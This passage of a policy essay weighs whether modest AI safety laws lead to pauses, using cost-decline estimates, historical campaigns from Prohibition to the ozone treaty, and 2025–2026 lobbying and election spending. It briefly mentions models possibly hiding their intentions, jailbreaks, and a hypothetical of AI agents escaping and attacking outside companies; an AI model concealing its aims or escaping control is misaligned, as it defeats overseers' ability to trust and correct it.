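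Hanson gave a range of threefold to thirtyfold for the yearly fall in the cost of using AI to answer questions, but many proposed rules apply to training AI. For a rough comparison, by Carlsmith's figure the computing power a task needs halves every eight months, and by Belrose's the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. Together, these figures imply that costs fall by a factor of about 3.7 a year.

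| Yearly fall in cost | Cost in three years of a capability that costs $1 billion today | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Hanson's low figure) | $37 million | 6.3 years |
| 3.7-fold (Carlsmith's and Belrose's figures) | $19 million | 5.2 years |
| 10-fold (Hanson's main figure) | $1 million | 3 years |
| 30-fold (Hanson's high figure) | $37,000 | 2 years |

Even the slowest of these rates only about doubles the time, so Hanson's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

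One way to keep the rules narrow is to regulate only the most powerful systems of the day and exempt older capabilities as the frontier advances. Hanson replies that if the rules hold the frontier back, more and more developers will catch up with it and come under them. He also sees no clear boundary between AI and other software, and notes that agencies tend to extend their reach even when technology and public opinion stay the same. He thinks effective control would need something close to a world government. Hanson accepts that a bad enough danger could justify all this, but considers "pause" a misleading name for rules that would last as long as regulators stayed worried.

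His argument is strong against a long pause and much weaker against disclosure laws. SB 1047, for example, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, a training run that costs that much today will eventually fall below the threshold. ARI's blueprint and Anthropic's June framework also have financial thresholds. If legislators left such thresholds unchanged, increasingly capable models would fall outside the laws. Legislators would have to widen the laws to cover those models, and might well do so after a cheap, unregulated model caused serious harm.

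Governments could also give up on controlling AI. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) notes that American export controls on strong encryption failed in the 1990s, once it was freely available worldwide. Frontier AI is easier to control for now, because customers use it through the developer's service and it usually needs a data centre to run. If those advantages disappeared, governments would have to choose between the much wider surveillance Hanson expects and largely ineffective rules.

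### Barnett's three routes to an indefinite pause

Barnett estimated the chance of an indefinite pause in 2023 at between 10% and 50%. He meant legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with leaving developers alone. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes three ways this could happen:

- Governments could openly ban the technology because people fear it, as many have banned human cloning.
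- They could adopt a temporary pause and keep extending it, as Germany did with its three-month halt to nuclear power in 2011.
- They could write rules so strict that hardly anyone can satisfy them, which is Barnett's view of American nuclear regulation.

Barnett thought governments would extend a temporary pause by default. Developers can't prove that a model is safe if it might be hiding its intentions. The sudden jump in capability that Belrose feared gives governments another reason to extend a pause. People who want to protect jobs or who like things as they are may also defend the pause, for reasons unrelated to extinction. Advocates who sincerely wanted a short pause might be unable to end it.

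The third route is the most direct one from ordinary regulation to an indefinite pause, as Anthropic's complaint about the Fable order illustrates. Anthropic said that probably no company can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The government could therefore halt releases indefinitely without ever deciding to do so. But it approved Fable within three weeks, so either it never meant to require complete resistance or it soon dropped that requirement.

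Barnett's range covers all three routes and every possible cause, including accidents, so it doesn't show how much a particular bill would change the odds, and he didn't estimate that separately. If a disclosure law raised the chance of an indefinite pause from 30% to 32%, a legislator who dreaded a pause might still accept the increase in return for the law's benefits.

Katja Grace responds to fears of a permanent halt by arguing that people would probably restart a technology they had stopped. Part of Barnett's own argument supports her. He wrote that a country that broke a global pause might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Unless governments built the global police state he feared, a pause would probably end eventually, even if its supporters wanted it to last.

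The moratoriums that Barnett mentions are mixed evidence, since scientists soon resumed work on recombinant DNA but the bans on human cloning remain. AI is worth so much more money than cloning that Grace's prediction seems more likely to be right, even if wolajacy is right that investors would be slow to return. But her reply addresses only the fear that a pause would last forever. People who hope AI will cure diseases could reasonably object to a 15-year pause, because many of today's patients would die before it ended.

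### What stops a slope

Restrictions become harder to extend when people can see the losses they cause. The Fable order deprived customers of a product they were already using and cost Anthropic money. Critics also said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The government hasn't said how much these objections mattered. But when Lutnick announced the approval of Fable, he said it would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", as quoted in Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). A disclosure law takes away almost nothing the public would notice, so this resistance does little to stop lawmakers from adding more disclosure rules. It would be much stronger against a pause, which would deprive people of better models they were expecting.

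Opponents of restrictions also organise. Cybersecurity experts wrote to ask the government to reverse the Fable order. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but immediately said they shouldn't become permanent, and Altman objected to "the government picking the customers". Volokh thinks alert pressure groups are an important defence against slippery slopes, because they draw attention to small steps that voters would otherwise ignore. AI companies can afford this kind of opposition better than most industries can.

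Moderates who hold the balance of power can stop one restriction from leading to another. Suppose 30% of legislators want no law, 40% want only disclosure, and 30% want licensing. The moderates can vote with the supporters of licensing to pass a disclosure law, then with the opponents of regulation to block licensing. Licensing can pass only if the moderates change their minds, their number shrinks, or licensing becomes less expensive.

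A modest law may also reduce demand for stricter ones. If mandatory tests find dangerous faults and companies fix them before release, some supporters of a pause may decide that a pause is no longer worth its risks, like the advocate in the earlier calculation whose estimate fell to 4%. Voters who have seen Congress act may turn to other problems. Volokh warns that blocking a modest measure can anger the public until it demands a drastic one. Events in 2026 are consistent with this, because requests grew quickly while Congress passed no major AI safety law, though the year's incidents explain the growth more directly.

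A law relieves public pressure only as long as it seems to be working. If another group of AI agents escaped and attacked outside companies a month after Congress passed a testing law, voters would probably demand something stronger. They might have demanded it even without the law, but the law would have given Congress a testing agency whose powers it could expand.

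## What earlier movements did after their first successes

Three years of AI politics is too short a record to show what advocates do a decade or two after their first law, but older campaigns provide examples for both sides of the argument. American temperance campaigners started with bans in single towns and eventually won a national ban on alcohol. Opponents of nuclear testing won a partial ban in 1963, but a complete ban is still not in force.

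### From dry towns to national Prohibition

The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893, spent its first twenty years mostly asking for local option, which let voters in a town or county decide whether to allow alcohol sales there. Illinois passed a local option law in 1907, and by 1910 alcohol sales were illegal in 40 of its 102 counties.

In 1913 the Anti-Saloon League began asking for a constitutional amendment to ban alcohol nationwide. That December more than 4,000 supporters marched through Washington to deliver a draft to Congress, according to the Westerville History Museum's *The March to National Prohibition*. The League sent out about 20,000 speakers and kept a printing plant running day and night, but the first vote fell short of the required two-thirds majority. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* says that the League and its allies won the necessary majorities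 in the 1916 elections, and that the First World War then helped them present giving up alcohol as a patriotic sacrifice. Congress passed the amendment in December 1917, and the states ratified it by January 1919.

This is close to what critics of AI regulation predict, and success was part of the cause. Early in 1913 Congress overrode President Taft's veto to pass the Webb-Kenyon Act, which banned shipments of liquor that broke a dry state's laws. The League now knew how strong it was in Congress, and within the year it was asking for far more. The income tax amendment of 1913, which the League had also campaigned for, removed a practical obstacle by giving the federal government another source of money. The government had depended on alcohol taxes, so brewers such as Adolphus Busch were confident that a national ban would never come, as the National WWI Museum and Memorial explains.

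Local bans also led to larger demands because they didn't work well. *Rail Liquor* (Woodward-Burns, 2025) traces the national campaign for prohibition partly to the railways, which carried liquor from Midwestern breweries and distilleries into dry states. Congress tried to stop this in 1890, but a Supreme Court ruling in 1898 left a large loophole. If a customer bought liquor before it crossed the border, the dry state couldn't act until the customer received it. People who had won a ban in their own state therefore had a reason to want a ban in the states that supplied the liquor. Supporters of a state AI law could end up in the same position, because people can use a model over the internet from anywhere.

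The idea of a national ban predated the League. The publishing arm of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union issued a guide to a national prohibition amendment in 1889, and campaigners concentrated on the states after Congress rebuffed them. The League's early literature was more modest. *The Anti-Saloon Conflict*, an account of the League's beginnings in Oberlin, calls drinking "largely a local question", though it leaves room for state and national laws. The march of 1913 might have surprised a voter who had read only that pamphlet, but not one who had followed the movement.

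Szymanski (2003), in *Pathways to Prohibition*, argues that moderation made the League effective. The prohibitionists of the 1880s had limited success. After 1900 the movement turned to smaller, local goals, and these campaigns built the base of supporters that later won the amendment. AI advocates took a similar turn when they moved from the pause letter of 2023 to disclosure laws. One of Szymanski's chapters is titled "Turning Moderates into Radicals", which is what critics fear. But a 2004 review of the book concludes that national reform needed favourable conditions as well as local successes.

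Woodward-Burns says the national ban went against voters' preferences, whereas Ohio State University says prohibition was widely popular even before the war. Both could be right, because state legislatures ratified the amendment and many of them gave rural districts more than their share of seats. An organised movement may be able to escalate further than most voters want.

The League kept making requests after it won. In November 1925 it planned to ask Congress for jail sentences for commercial bootleggers and the deportation of foreigners who broke the alcohol laws, according to a press report headed *Winning All Along the Line*. After the country repealed Prohibition in 1933, the League's requests became smaller again. In *Immediate Legislative Objectives*, an undated leaflet that seems to come from West Virginia in those years, the Anti-Saloon League asked for a workable local option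 law as one step towards a permanent solution. For about forty years the League asked for whatever it thought it could get, while its aim hardly changed.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, initially required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. These chemicals cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays but destroyed ozone high in the atmosphere. In London in 1990, governments decided to eliminate them by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline forward from 2000 to 1996, so manufacturers that had accepted a 50% cut faced an almost complete ban less than a decade after the original agreement.

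The stronger demand came before the treaty. American negotiators had first sought eventual cuts of up to 95%, but European governments bargained them down. The 1990 and 1992 amendments gave the Americans slightly more than they had originally asked for.

This happened mainly because of new evidence. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers were still arguing about its cause when governments signed the protocol. Research flights over Antarctica that season pointed to chlorine from CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern hemisphere. Within weeks DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

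The first treaty made the later ones easier, though. It committed governments to review the limits against the latest science from 1990 onwards, and the promised cuts gave chemical companies a reason to develop substitutes. Companies that had invested in substitutes stood to gain from a ban on the original chemicals. The critics are right that a modest agreement helped to produce a strict one here, but it is an odd example for them to choose because few people regret the result.

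Governments later extended the Montreal Protocol beyond its original purpose of protecting the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products, don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali in 2016, governments agreed to phase them down, mainly to limit climate change. They used the protocol because nearly every country already belonged to it and it had a record of working. An AI treaty that began with dangerous training runs could similarly expand to cover something its sponsors had never discussed.

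### The test ban that stayed partial

Campaigners against nuclear testing wanted to end all nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The three governments couldn't agree on how many inspections were needed to detect secret underground tests. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Its preamble committed them to seek an end to all nuclear tests "for all time".

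*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* counts the nuclear testing moratorium as one that became a permanent ban. That is true of atmospheric tests, although the moratorium had collapsed two years before the 1963 treaty replaced it. The treaty did much less as a first step towards ending all testing. The nuclear powers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, most of them underground. A comprehensive treaty was not ready for signature until 1996. It can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

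The partial test ban of 1963 probably helped delay a comprehensive one. Radioactive fallout had frightened parents because it drifted across continents and turned up in milk and in children's teeth. Moving tests underground mostly ended the fallout, and the mass movement shrank even though the arms race continued. Weapons designers could still do nearly everything they wanted. The remaining activists didn't lower their demands, but they had lost much of their audience.

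Advocates of a pause could lose their audience in the same way if a testing law ended incidents like the one at Hugging Face, even if the law did little to reduce the chance of extinction.

The campaign against nuclear testing eventually got much of what it wanted by other means. By the end of 1998, every country that had ever tested a nuclear weapon had stopped, mostly because the Cold War was over and computer simulations could replace some tests. The behaviour a treaty would ban can therefore become rare even if the treaty stalls.

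### A pause that scientists ended themselves

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried about making bacteria that could resist antibiotics or spread cancer. No law required this, but researchers complied.

The pause lasted less than a year. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk of each experiment, but that the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and began loosening them within a few years, as the work continued without any disasters and tests showed that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the lab.

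Other people did try to escalate restrictions on recombinant DNA research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress proposed national laws the following year. Many biologists, including some who had asked for the original pause, lobbied against these bills, and none passed.

This example supports the view that advocates of a pause can sincerely want it to be temporary. The scientists had said in advance what they needed to find out, and they wanted to get back to work. Some AI researchers who favour a pause are in the same position, but many campaigners are not AI researchers and would lose nothing if the pause continued. Checking whether a weakened bacterium could survive in the human gut was also much easier than checking whether a model is hiding its intentions.

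### Nuclear power in Germany and the United States

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel shut Germany's oldest reactors for three months while experts reviewed their safety. None of them restarted. In June, parliament voted to close all the country's reactors by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023 after a short extension.

Merkel's government had extended the lives of the reactors only months earlier. But Germany's Green party had wanted to close them since its foundation in 1980, and a coalition that included the Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002. Merkel largely returned to that plan, with an important state election less than two weeks away. The Greens had demanded a permanent shutdown long before the temporary moratorium, and the Fukushima accident created a majority for it. AI advocates who openly ask for a pause may be hoping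 that a majority will form for their demand too, preferably without an accident.

American reactor licensing expanded more gradually. In 1971 a federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to take environmental reviews more seriously. Congress gave regulation to a separate agency in 1974. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, that agency demanded expensive changes, including to plants already under construction.

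Regulation, which Barnett stressed, was only one reason why American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made large projects very expensive. Opponents used hearings and lawsuits to slow construction, and some wanted to end nuclear power altogether. But the rules tightened mostly because of judges, officials and an accident, so American nuclear power is mainly a warning about regulators. A company should keep this history in mind when it reads that ARI's proposed safety standards could become stricter but not looser. Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to speed up licensing in 2024, so the process can be reversed, but that was 45 years after Three Mile Island, which would be a long time for an AI company to wait.

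### What groups do when they reach their goal

Most advocacy groups never fully reach their goal. One that did was the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1938 to fight polio and which was famous for its March of Dimes fundraising campaigns. In 1951, when Jonas Salk was developing a polio vaccine with the foundation's money, its president, Basil O'Connor, could see that success would leave the foundation without its original purpose. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) reports that he compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car was about to become obsolete.

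O'Connor put an official called Melvin Glasser "in charge of worrying" about what to do next. Gallup polled 2,000 members of the public, and Columbia University researchers interviewed another 1,000 along with 234 leaders of local chapters. Glasser drew up 28 criteria for a new cause and identified 16 neglected problems, including alcoholism and juvenile delinquency. In 1958, three years after trials showed the vaccine worked, the foundation announced it would take on birth defects and arthritis as well as polio.

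The foundation looked for a problem that would suit its organisation, and rejected the diseases of old age partly because they wouldn't interest its chapters. In *Defining preventable birth defects*, Dron (2025) found from the foundation's archives that staff wanted a broad subject that would keep volunteers and small donors. Glasser advised that any new programme needed at least a slight promise that research would one day solve the problem, and that donors' "fantasy hope" would make up for how slight it was. O'Connor prepared to be asked at the launch whether the programme was so broad that it amounted to a blank cheque.

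The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation just before it reached its goal. In 1957 he predicted that it would adapt, because its volunteers had already made it more than a polio charity. His encyclopedia article *Voluntary Associations* connects this with Peter Blau's theory of the "succession of goals". According to Blau, an organisation that achieves its objectives has to find new ones to motivate its members and justify its existence.

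Critics of AI safety groups can find some support in Blau, since the groups have staff, donors and offices, and few people want to eliminate their own jobs. But the March of Dimes moved to a different problem rather than demanding ever stricter measures against polio. An AI group that had run out of goals might turn to children's use of chatbots or to biological weapons. A disclosure law wouldn't put a group in O'Connor's position if its staff believe that AI may kill everyone, because they would still have their original goal and wouldn't need a new one to justify asking for more.

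Success also made the March of Dimes poorer. Donations began to fall in 1954, before the final results of the vaccine trial, and kept falling for a decade. By 1959 the chapters in half of the states were insolvent. Contributions rose again only in 1965, when the foundation concentrated on birth defects, and didn't return to their 1954 peak until the 1980s. The argument that advocates will keep escalating depends on each victory giving them more influence, but a victory can reduce their influence if donors think the problem is solved and give less.

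Sills warned that clear success is so rare that hardly anyone had studied it. He compared four other organisations, but they mostly had to adapt to a changing society rather than to their own success. The YMCA put less emphasis on saving souls and more on sport, and it grew. The Townsend Organization, which had campaigned for old-age pensions during the Depression, declined into providing recreation for the elderly and selling goods to support itself. Sills thought the cases were too fragmentary to show when an organisation will adapt successfully.

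Later theorists were equally cautious. An older school, following Max Weber and Robert Michels, had expected movement organisations to become more conservative and more focused on their own survival. Zald and his student Roberta Ash replied in 1966 that neither change was inevitable. Their retrospective, *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* (Garner and Zald, 2012; Garner is Ash's later name), lists the possible outcomes: such groups can vanish, decline, grow, split, merge or become more radical. Their theory makes escalation after a success possible but not especially likely.

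There is also a little experimental evidence against the idea that success leads individual activists to escalate. *When social movements fail or succeed* compared students who saw their movement as failing with students who saw it as succeeding. Among those already taking part, students in the failure group were the most willing to take further action. The evidence was fairly weak for accepted forms of protest (p = 0.089) and somewhat stronger for forms that break social rules (p = 0.038). The students reported intentions, and being willing to protest again isn't the same as asking for a stricter law. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that defeating a modest bill would make its supporters give up.

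### Four features, and which of them AI shares

Whether a restriction expanded seems to have depended partly on whether campaigners had announced their final aim, whether the harm was visible, whether substitutes existed, and whether one country could undermine the arrangement by refusing to join.

| Case | Final aim public from the start? | Harm visible? | Substitutes? | Could one country spoil it? |
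|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol in the US | Yes for the wider movement, less so in the League's local campaigns | Yes | An income tax for the government, little for drinkers | No, but one state could |
| Ozone treaty | Yes, for American negotiators | Yes, after the ozone hole | Yes, within a few years | Partly, though members restricted trade with outsiders |
| Nuclear tests | Yes | Fallout was; underground tests mostly weren't | Underground tests, later computers | Yes |
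| Recombinant DNA | Yes, a temporary pause | No | Weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories | Yes, but none tried |
| German reactors | Yes, for the Greens | Yes, at Fukushima | Coal, gas, wind and solar | No |
| American reactors | Only for some opponents | Yes, after Three Mile Island | Coal and gas | No |
| Frontier AI | Yes for PauseAI, unclear for many incremental groups | Hacking is; extinction isn't | Existing models, for many uses | Yes for a pause, hardly for disclosure |

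None of these movements suddenly revealed an extreme aim that nobody had heard of. Temperance campaigners, American ozone negotiators, opponents of nuclear tests and the German Greens had all asked for the larger measure before they won the smaller one. Berg's group asked for a temporary pause and then let it end. The League's pamphlet, however, was a poor guide to what would happen in 1913. These cases suggest that critics can learn a good deal from what the whole AI safety movement says in public, and less from the literature of a single moderate group.

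Substitutes may have mattered most. Governments could give up CFCs because refrigerators worked without them. Underground nuclear tests could replace atmospheric ones, which made the partial ban easier to accept, but for decades weapons designers had no good substitute for testing itself. AI looks more like nuclear testing. Companies can comply with incremental rules and still sell better models every few months, but under a pause nothing would replace the cures and profits that people expect from those models. This is a reason to expect disclosure and model-testing rules to spread more easily than a halt.

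When liquor from wet states undermined the dry ones, campaigners went to Congress and got a rule that bound every state. Fear that a rival would cheat instead held back a complete nuclear test ban, because nobody had the authority to compel governments to comply. AI has both problems. If companies could escape state laws by moving, advocates could reasonably ask Congress for a federal law, and might well get it. But nobody has the authority to make a country join a global pause, so going from national law to a worldwide halt is much harder than going from state to federal law.

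The ozone treaty's members got around this by refusing to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer members helped pay poorer ones' costs. Free Beacon argues that treaties alone don't stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that most American allies did without the bomb because they trusted the United States to defend them. Countries that agreed to pause AI might similarly expect protection against anyone who didn't, along with a share of the benefits when development resumed.

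Visible harms helped several earlier restrictions grow, but AI's visible harms come only from its lesser dangers. The ozone treaty was easy to strengthen because ozone-depleting chemicals had good substitutes, which AI lacks. A pause would also be as vulnerable to defection as a test ban. These features suggest that advocates of strict AI rules are likely to keep asking for stronger domestic regulation, with some success, and to find a global pause very difficult to obtain.

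### Why famous cases give no base rate

Prohibition is famous because it went so far, while campaigns that won a labelling law and then disbanded get little attention. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 movements each win a modest law, and ten of them go on to win a ban. If historians write about eight of those ten but only four of the other 90, a reader will conclude that two-thirds of movements end in a ban, when the true figure is 10%. Any list of well-known slippery slopes has the same bias.

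Lists that include cases on both sides don't solve the problem. Barnett names three moratoriums that authorities soon lifted, including a 2014 one on research that makes viruses more dangerous, and three that became indefinite bans. An even split among the examples one writer thought of doesn't mean that the next moratorium has a 50% chance of becoming permanent. The cases also differ in whose decisions they involve. Germany's reactor closures and the Montreal amendments were decisions by governments, so they aren't direct evidence of how often advocates raise their demands.

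To find a usable rate of escalation, a researcher would have to list every group that won a first law on some technology in, say, the 1970s, and only then look up what each one asked for next. *Politik auf der Straße?*, a German review of research on social movements, finds that there are still fairly few studies of the movements' influence, because influence is harder to measure than protest. It adds that activists often disagree about what counts as success. The same problem would arise with AI safety advocates, since SB 53 was a clear victory for Encode but hardly one for PauseAI.

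## How fear of later demands affects bargaining over present laws

Legislators who vote on an AI bill in 2027 will have to guess what the AI safety movement will do next, without waiting for a historical count of what earlier movements did. The guess matters even to those who like the bill. A legislator may think that publishing safety plans is sensible and cheap, yet vote against requiring it because they expect the bill's supporters to return with more allies and ask for a pause.

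### The commitment problem

Advocates could promise to seek nothing beyond disclosure rules in return for votes, and some opponents would accept if they could rely on that promise. Political scientists call the difficulty of relying on such a promise a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from an agreement, but one may later have a reason to break it, and nobody can force that side to keep it.

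An advocacy group can't guarantee that it won't demand more later, because its views, leadership and donors can change. It also can't make promises for people who join the debate afterward. In October 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and recursive self-improvement (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). No assurance from Encode during the fight over SB 53 could have bound him. Congress can't bind its successors either, because a later Congress can amend or repeal almost any law.

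Reputation makes a group's promise not to ask for more slightly more credible, because lobbyists deal with the same legislators for years and fewer would listen to a group that broke its word. But a group whose staff expect a catastrophe within five years has less reason than a farm lobby to care about its reputation in ten years. One advocate's new request also changes how opponents see all the other advocates. After Amodei asked for a slowdown, Dossier wrote that the campaign had "exposed the doomers' agenda", as though his essay revealed the purpose of everyone's earlier, milder requests.

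Advocates also fear later demands from their opponents. A company that accepts audits this year may lobby next year to cut the auditors' budget, so advocates hesitate to make lasting concessions in exchange for audits.

### When an opponent should refuse a law they like

An opponent of a pause who thinks this through should accept a law if

benefit − cost > loss from a pause × rise in the chance of a pause that the law causes.

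Suppose the law's benefit is 3, its harm is 2, and a pause would be a loss of 100, all in the same units. Leaving aside its effect on the chance of a pause, the law has a net benefit of 1. Raising that chance by one percentage point adds an expected loss of 0.01 × 100, which is also 1. The opponent should therefore refuse the law if it raises the chance of a pause by more than one percentage point.

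The formula includes only the change that the law causes, not the chance that advocates will ask for a pause, and the two can differ greatly.

| What the opponent believes | Chance of a pause without the law | Chance with the law | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates will certainly ask for a pause, and the law barely helps them | 30% | 30.5% | 0.5 | Accept |
| Advocates may ask, and the law would give them momentum | 10% | 12% | 2 | Refuse |
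| The law gives them some momentum but prevents some accidents | 18% | 17% | −1 | Accept |

In the last row, the chance of a serious AI accident is 20% without the law and 15% with it. A pause follows half the time if there is an accident and 10% of the time if there isn't. Preventing accidents therefore lowers the chance of a pause from 18% to 16%, and the momentum raises it to 17%. Because the law makes a pause less likely overall, this opponent should accept it even if it cost 3.5, which is more than its direct benefit.

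An opponent can reasonably refuse a law even if they think escalation is unlikely. They might be 90% sure that a disclosure law would have no effect on later politics but fear a 10% chance that it would make a pause 15 percentage points more likely. The average rise is 1.5 points, which is enough to refuse if they put the loss from a pause at 100. If they put it at 20, they could tolerate a rise of up to five points. People who disagree about a bill that would restrict almost nobody may therefore be disagreeing about how bad a pause would be.

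Pause supporters make the same calculation but count a higher chance of a pause as a gain. A two-point rise, which the opponent counts as a loss of 2, gives supporters a reason to back a law they think nearly useless. When ARI called SB 53 a good first step, it encouraged supporters who wanted more but could only worry a legislator who wanted nothing further.

Under the formula, if the law raises the chance of a pause by two percentage points, the opponent needs a further gain of 1 to accept it. Advocates can close that gap by reducing how much the law raises the chance of a pause, which is the purpose of expiry dates and similar devices, or by adding something the opponent values. In American AI policy, the main concession on offer has been the removal of state laws.

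### Leading the Future

Some of the largest investors in AI have preferred to fight the legislators who write AI laws. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million, and its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, 2025). The investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the search company Perplexity also backed it. A nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors and planned to spend at least $10 million on advertisements for federal rather than state regulation (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025).

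The leaders of the super PAC Leading the Future, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, said they were responding to "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment". In its launch announcement, the group promised to oppose "unduly constraining or delaying AI development" (Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025)). A spokesman, Jesse Hunt, later warned of "extreme ideological gatekeepers" (Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026)). These statements are more about the other side's aims than about the text of any bill. But none of them mentions a global pause, and people with billions of dollars in AI companies would fight expensive rules even if escalation were impossible.

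The group's choice of first target is better evidence. In November 2025 it singled out Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In *Alex Bores: Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores writes that the group's founders wanted to "make an example" of him. The RAISE Act became law six months before the primary, so beating Bores could not undo it. Spending money against him made sense only as a way to influence later laws, by keeping him out of Congress or frightening other politicians. But the later law that donors feared may have been a national RAISE Act rather than a pause.

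Bores lost in June 2026 after the super PAC Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to Hashim and Irwin. The race also mobilised AI safety advocates, and OpenAI's staff protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. He wrote that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here", in a message quoted in Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*. Conway said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

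Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won in November, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* appeared. Many of them held safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Public First, a rival network funded by Anthropic and other supporters of stricter rules, spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53. The results don't test either side's message very well, because both networks largely stayed out of the general election contests, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

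Donors can't hold politicians to a position any better than advocates can hold their successors to one. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Fear of later demands may still block a lot of legislation. After the election, Hunt pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats, so even a united party would need four Republicans. This can give opponents of a pause some reassurance, since every later bill will need 60 votes too. But repealing a law will also take 60 votes, which gives opponents a reason to be careful about accepting one they might regret.

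### The fight over federal preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies mostly defend it as a way to avoid fifty sets of rules, but it also guards against escalation in the states. Andrew Ng, founder of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) that one state's bad law could stifle AI development in all the others and perhaps worldwide. He also thought that opponents of AI kept changing their arguments to find one that would slow AI down, and had turned to the states after failing in Washington.

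Simple arithmetic gives Ng's fear some support. If each of 50 states had a 2% chance of passing a law that in practice stopped frontier development, and the states acted independently, the chance that at least one would pass such a law would be about 64%. States copy one another and react to the same events, so the real figure would be lower if each state's chance were still 2%. Still, a company that can live with every existing state law might reasonably want to prevent the other forty-odd states from passing their own.

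The campaign to block state AI laws has failed repeatedly in Congress. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported a ten-year moratorium on these laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. House Republicans then failed to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", though they could still protect children and prevent fraud (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)).

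The White House opposed even a modest AI bill from a fellow Republican, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". An opponent worried only about the cost of complying would normally suggest amendments. Refusing to discuss any wording could reflect fear of what the bill might lead to, but it could equally reflect the view that states shouldn't regulate AI development at all. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by more than two to one and plans to bring the bill back.

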